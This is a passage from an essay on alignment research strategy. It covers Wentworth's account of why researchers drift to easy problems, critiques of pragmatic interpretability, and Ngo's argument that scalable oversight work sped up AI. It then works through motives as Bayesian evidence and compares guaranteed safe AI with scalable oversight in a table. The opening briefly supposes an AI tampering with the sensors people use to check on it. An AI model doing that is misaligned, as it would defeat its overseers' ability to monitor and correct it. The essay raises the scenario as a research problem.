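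Wentworth adds a more psychological explanation. A researcher notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and wonders how to manage without reliable sensors. The researcher can't see where to begin, goes back to an easier problem, and only later thinks of a justification, such as calling the easier problem a useful first step. Wentworth thinks that if somebody refuted this justification, the researcher would quickly find another.

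He also imagines a company leader who wants to build AGI first but needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks that racing and alignment are incompatible, while another has a theory that could just about be read as allowing a race. The leader adopts the second adviser's theory, perhaps sincerely. This scenario is close to the political claim, but the reassurance comes from mainstream work.

Wentworth assumes that the field is working on the wrong problems and links to arguments for this elsewhere. He concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones. His model therefore explains how a field could end up working on the wrong problems, but it doesn't show that this has happened in alignment research.

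One commenter compared Wentworth to the critics who insisted that neural networks only matched surface patterns and were no progress towards real intelligence. Wentworth replied that most work in any field is bad, but his complaint was that the most popular alignment work is bad. They agreed that interpretability might eventually solve central problems, though Wentworth thought this would take about ten times as long as we probably have.

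Some interpretability researchers have since proposed a more practical approach, which judges their work by whether it improves results on safety-related tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* acknowledges that this is appealing when time is short, but calls the idea "quietly broken". *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan it serves. Ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, but the post's author can't see how the pragmatic version could make as much difference. Funders who demand frequent, measurable progress may be encouraging this kind of shift toward pragmatic work.

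In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper says he thinks that past agendas, including both MIRI's theory and more practical research, concentrated on problems with limited resemblance to today's main ones. He also doubts that the field's investments in AI companies and alignment algorithms have made AI safer overall.

### Alignment work that speeds up AI

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that some mainstream work was worse than a distraction, because it helped companies build more capable AI. He uses "pragmatic alignment" for a culture in which people justified almost any AI work by its supposed benefits for safety, and hardly ever challenged one another for misusing such arguments.

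One of Ngo's main examples is scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI that is too capable for them to check alone. Researchers proposed several methods around 2018. As a first step, they trained AI on human ratings, starting with simple behaviours in toy environments and soon moving to language models. That work led to InstructGPT and contributed to ChatGPT, which attracted many billions of dollars of investment in AI. Ngo says the more principled methods that were supposed to follow mostly never came. As noted earlier, InstructGPT is an example of a negative alignment tax, and the advantage that made companies eager to adopt the method also made it likely to speed up AI development.

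Ngo also criticises the argument that faster progress now would prevent a more sudden and dangerous jump later. People used this argument to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and better public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would still limit progress. If safety researchers find a reason to speed up every input, no input will be left to limit progress.

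He doesn't claim to know that faster AI progress has been bad for the world. He is more confident that people ended up doing the opposite of what they had said they wanted, and that money, prestige and closeness to power made the arguments for doing so more persuasive. He includes himself, and says this was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead, but Ngo is unconvinced. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied more broadly that alignment progress will inevitably make AI more commercially valuable, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Current models could also do much more damage, but mostly don't. The leader would consider changing careers if work like this had made things worse on balance, but thought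 Ngo had counted the harms without carefully assessing the benefits.

Ngo answered that many things had gone well by luck, and that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. But if that is true, he can't show that the costs exceeded the benefits either. He has stronger evidence of self-serving reasoning than of net harm.

Another reply came from a member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague. In early 2023 the group saw several fairly obvious ways to make language models more capable, decided not to write about them, and continued with theory. It got almost no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding improved in 2026. People who keep working on theory under those conditions are probably not doing it for money or status, but they could still be wrong about the theory.

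### When a motive is evidence

A person's motive affects how much weight their opinion deserves, but not whether it is true. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 2% chance of success and then asks an expert about it. If experts endorse 80% of the agendas that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail (these numbers are also invented), an endorsement raises the chance to about 7.5%.

Now suppose the funder learns that this expert would have endorsed the agenda whatever its merits, because they can't bear to think that nothing will work. The endorsement is no longer evidence, so the estimate returns to 2%. It doesn't fall further, because the expert's need for hope doesn't affect whether the agenda will work. For the same reason, Segerie's stake in advocacy and the Anthropic team leader's job are reasons to check their arguments, not to reject them.

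Researchers' motives for believing in their work matter less when there is other evidence for it. If a computer has checked a proof, the mathematician's reasons for attempting it are irrelevant. But funders of agent foundations often have to rely on researchers' judgement, so a strong motive to believe can remove much of the case for a grant.

Motive is also informative when it explains a pattern of errors, such as raising estimates after good news but never lowering them after bad news. In the earlier example, 80% of agendas that will succeed reach a moderate milestone, but so do 30% of those that will fail. An agenda that will fail should therefore reach about three out of ten independent milestones of this kind. Someone who starts with an estimate of 2% and counts only the three successes will raise it to about 28%, while someone who also counts the seven failures will lower it to about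 0.006%.

Missing a hard milestone is only mildly bad news, so estimates don't need to fall far each time. But if reaching a milestone would have raised the estimate, missing it has to lower the estimate at least a little.

### Signs of a serious bet

A funder can't observe motives directly, but can look at what people do. Ngo suggests that people publicly state the beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. He also thinks integrity sometimes requires giving up money, prestige or power. The table adds three other signs and applies them all to guaranteed safe AI (a long shot) and scalable oversight (a mainstream approach).

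| Sign | Guaranteed safe AI | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters revise their views after bad news | Partly: Ammann now expects less from international agreement, but Dalrymple said his conviction was unchanged | Partly: Christiano published a retrospective, which Ngo gives him some credit for but finds defensive |
| They answer their critics by name | Yes: Ammann replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds and accepted some of their points | Yes: Anthropic's team leader replied to Ngo and said what would justify a change of career |
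| They work on the part most likely to fail | Less than before: ARIA has moved towards verified software, which depends less on models of the physical world | Disputed: Ngo doubts the methods will work on much more capable AI, while the team leader thinks researchers must study simple methods first |
| They don't use the agenda to oppose a slowdown | Yes: the original plan aimed at an agreement to restrict powerful AI | Mixed: companies used alignment work to justify building stronger models, but the team leader favours some proposals for a coordinated slowdown |
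| They accept costs for their beliefs | Somewhat: ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, but kept the money in the programme | Hard to tell: the work can also make AI products more valuable |

By most of these signs, guaranteed safe AI looks like a serious bet, and it compares well with scalable oversight, the mainstream agenda. Supporters of scalable oversight also engage with criticism, but a company would have commercial reasons to fund some of their work even if that work didn't help with superintelligence. The company's continued investment is therefore weak evidence that anyone inside it expects scalable oversight to work on a superintelligent system.

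The most worrying sign for guaranteed safe AI is its move towards verified software. ARIA had good reasons for the change, but Wentworth's model also predicts it, because software is easier to work on. A funder could ask ARIA whether the new projects would be worth their cost even if nobody ever built a good enough model of the physical world. If they would, the funder can value them as cybersecurity. If their value depends on the original plan, someone still has to be working on the world model.
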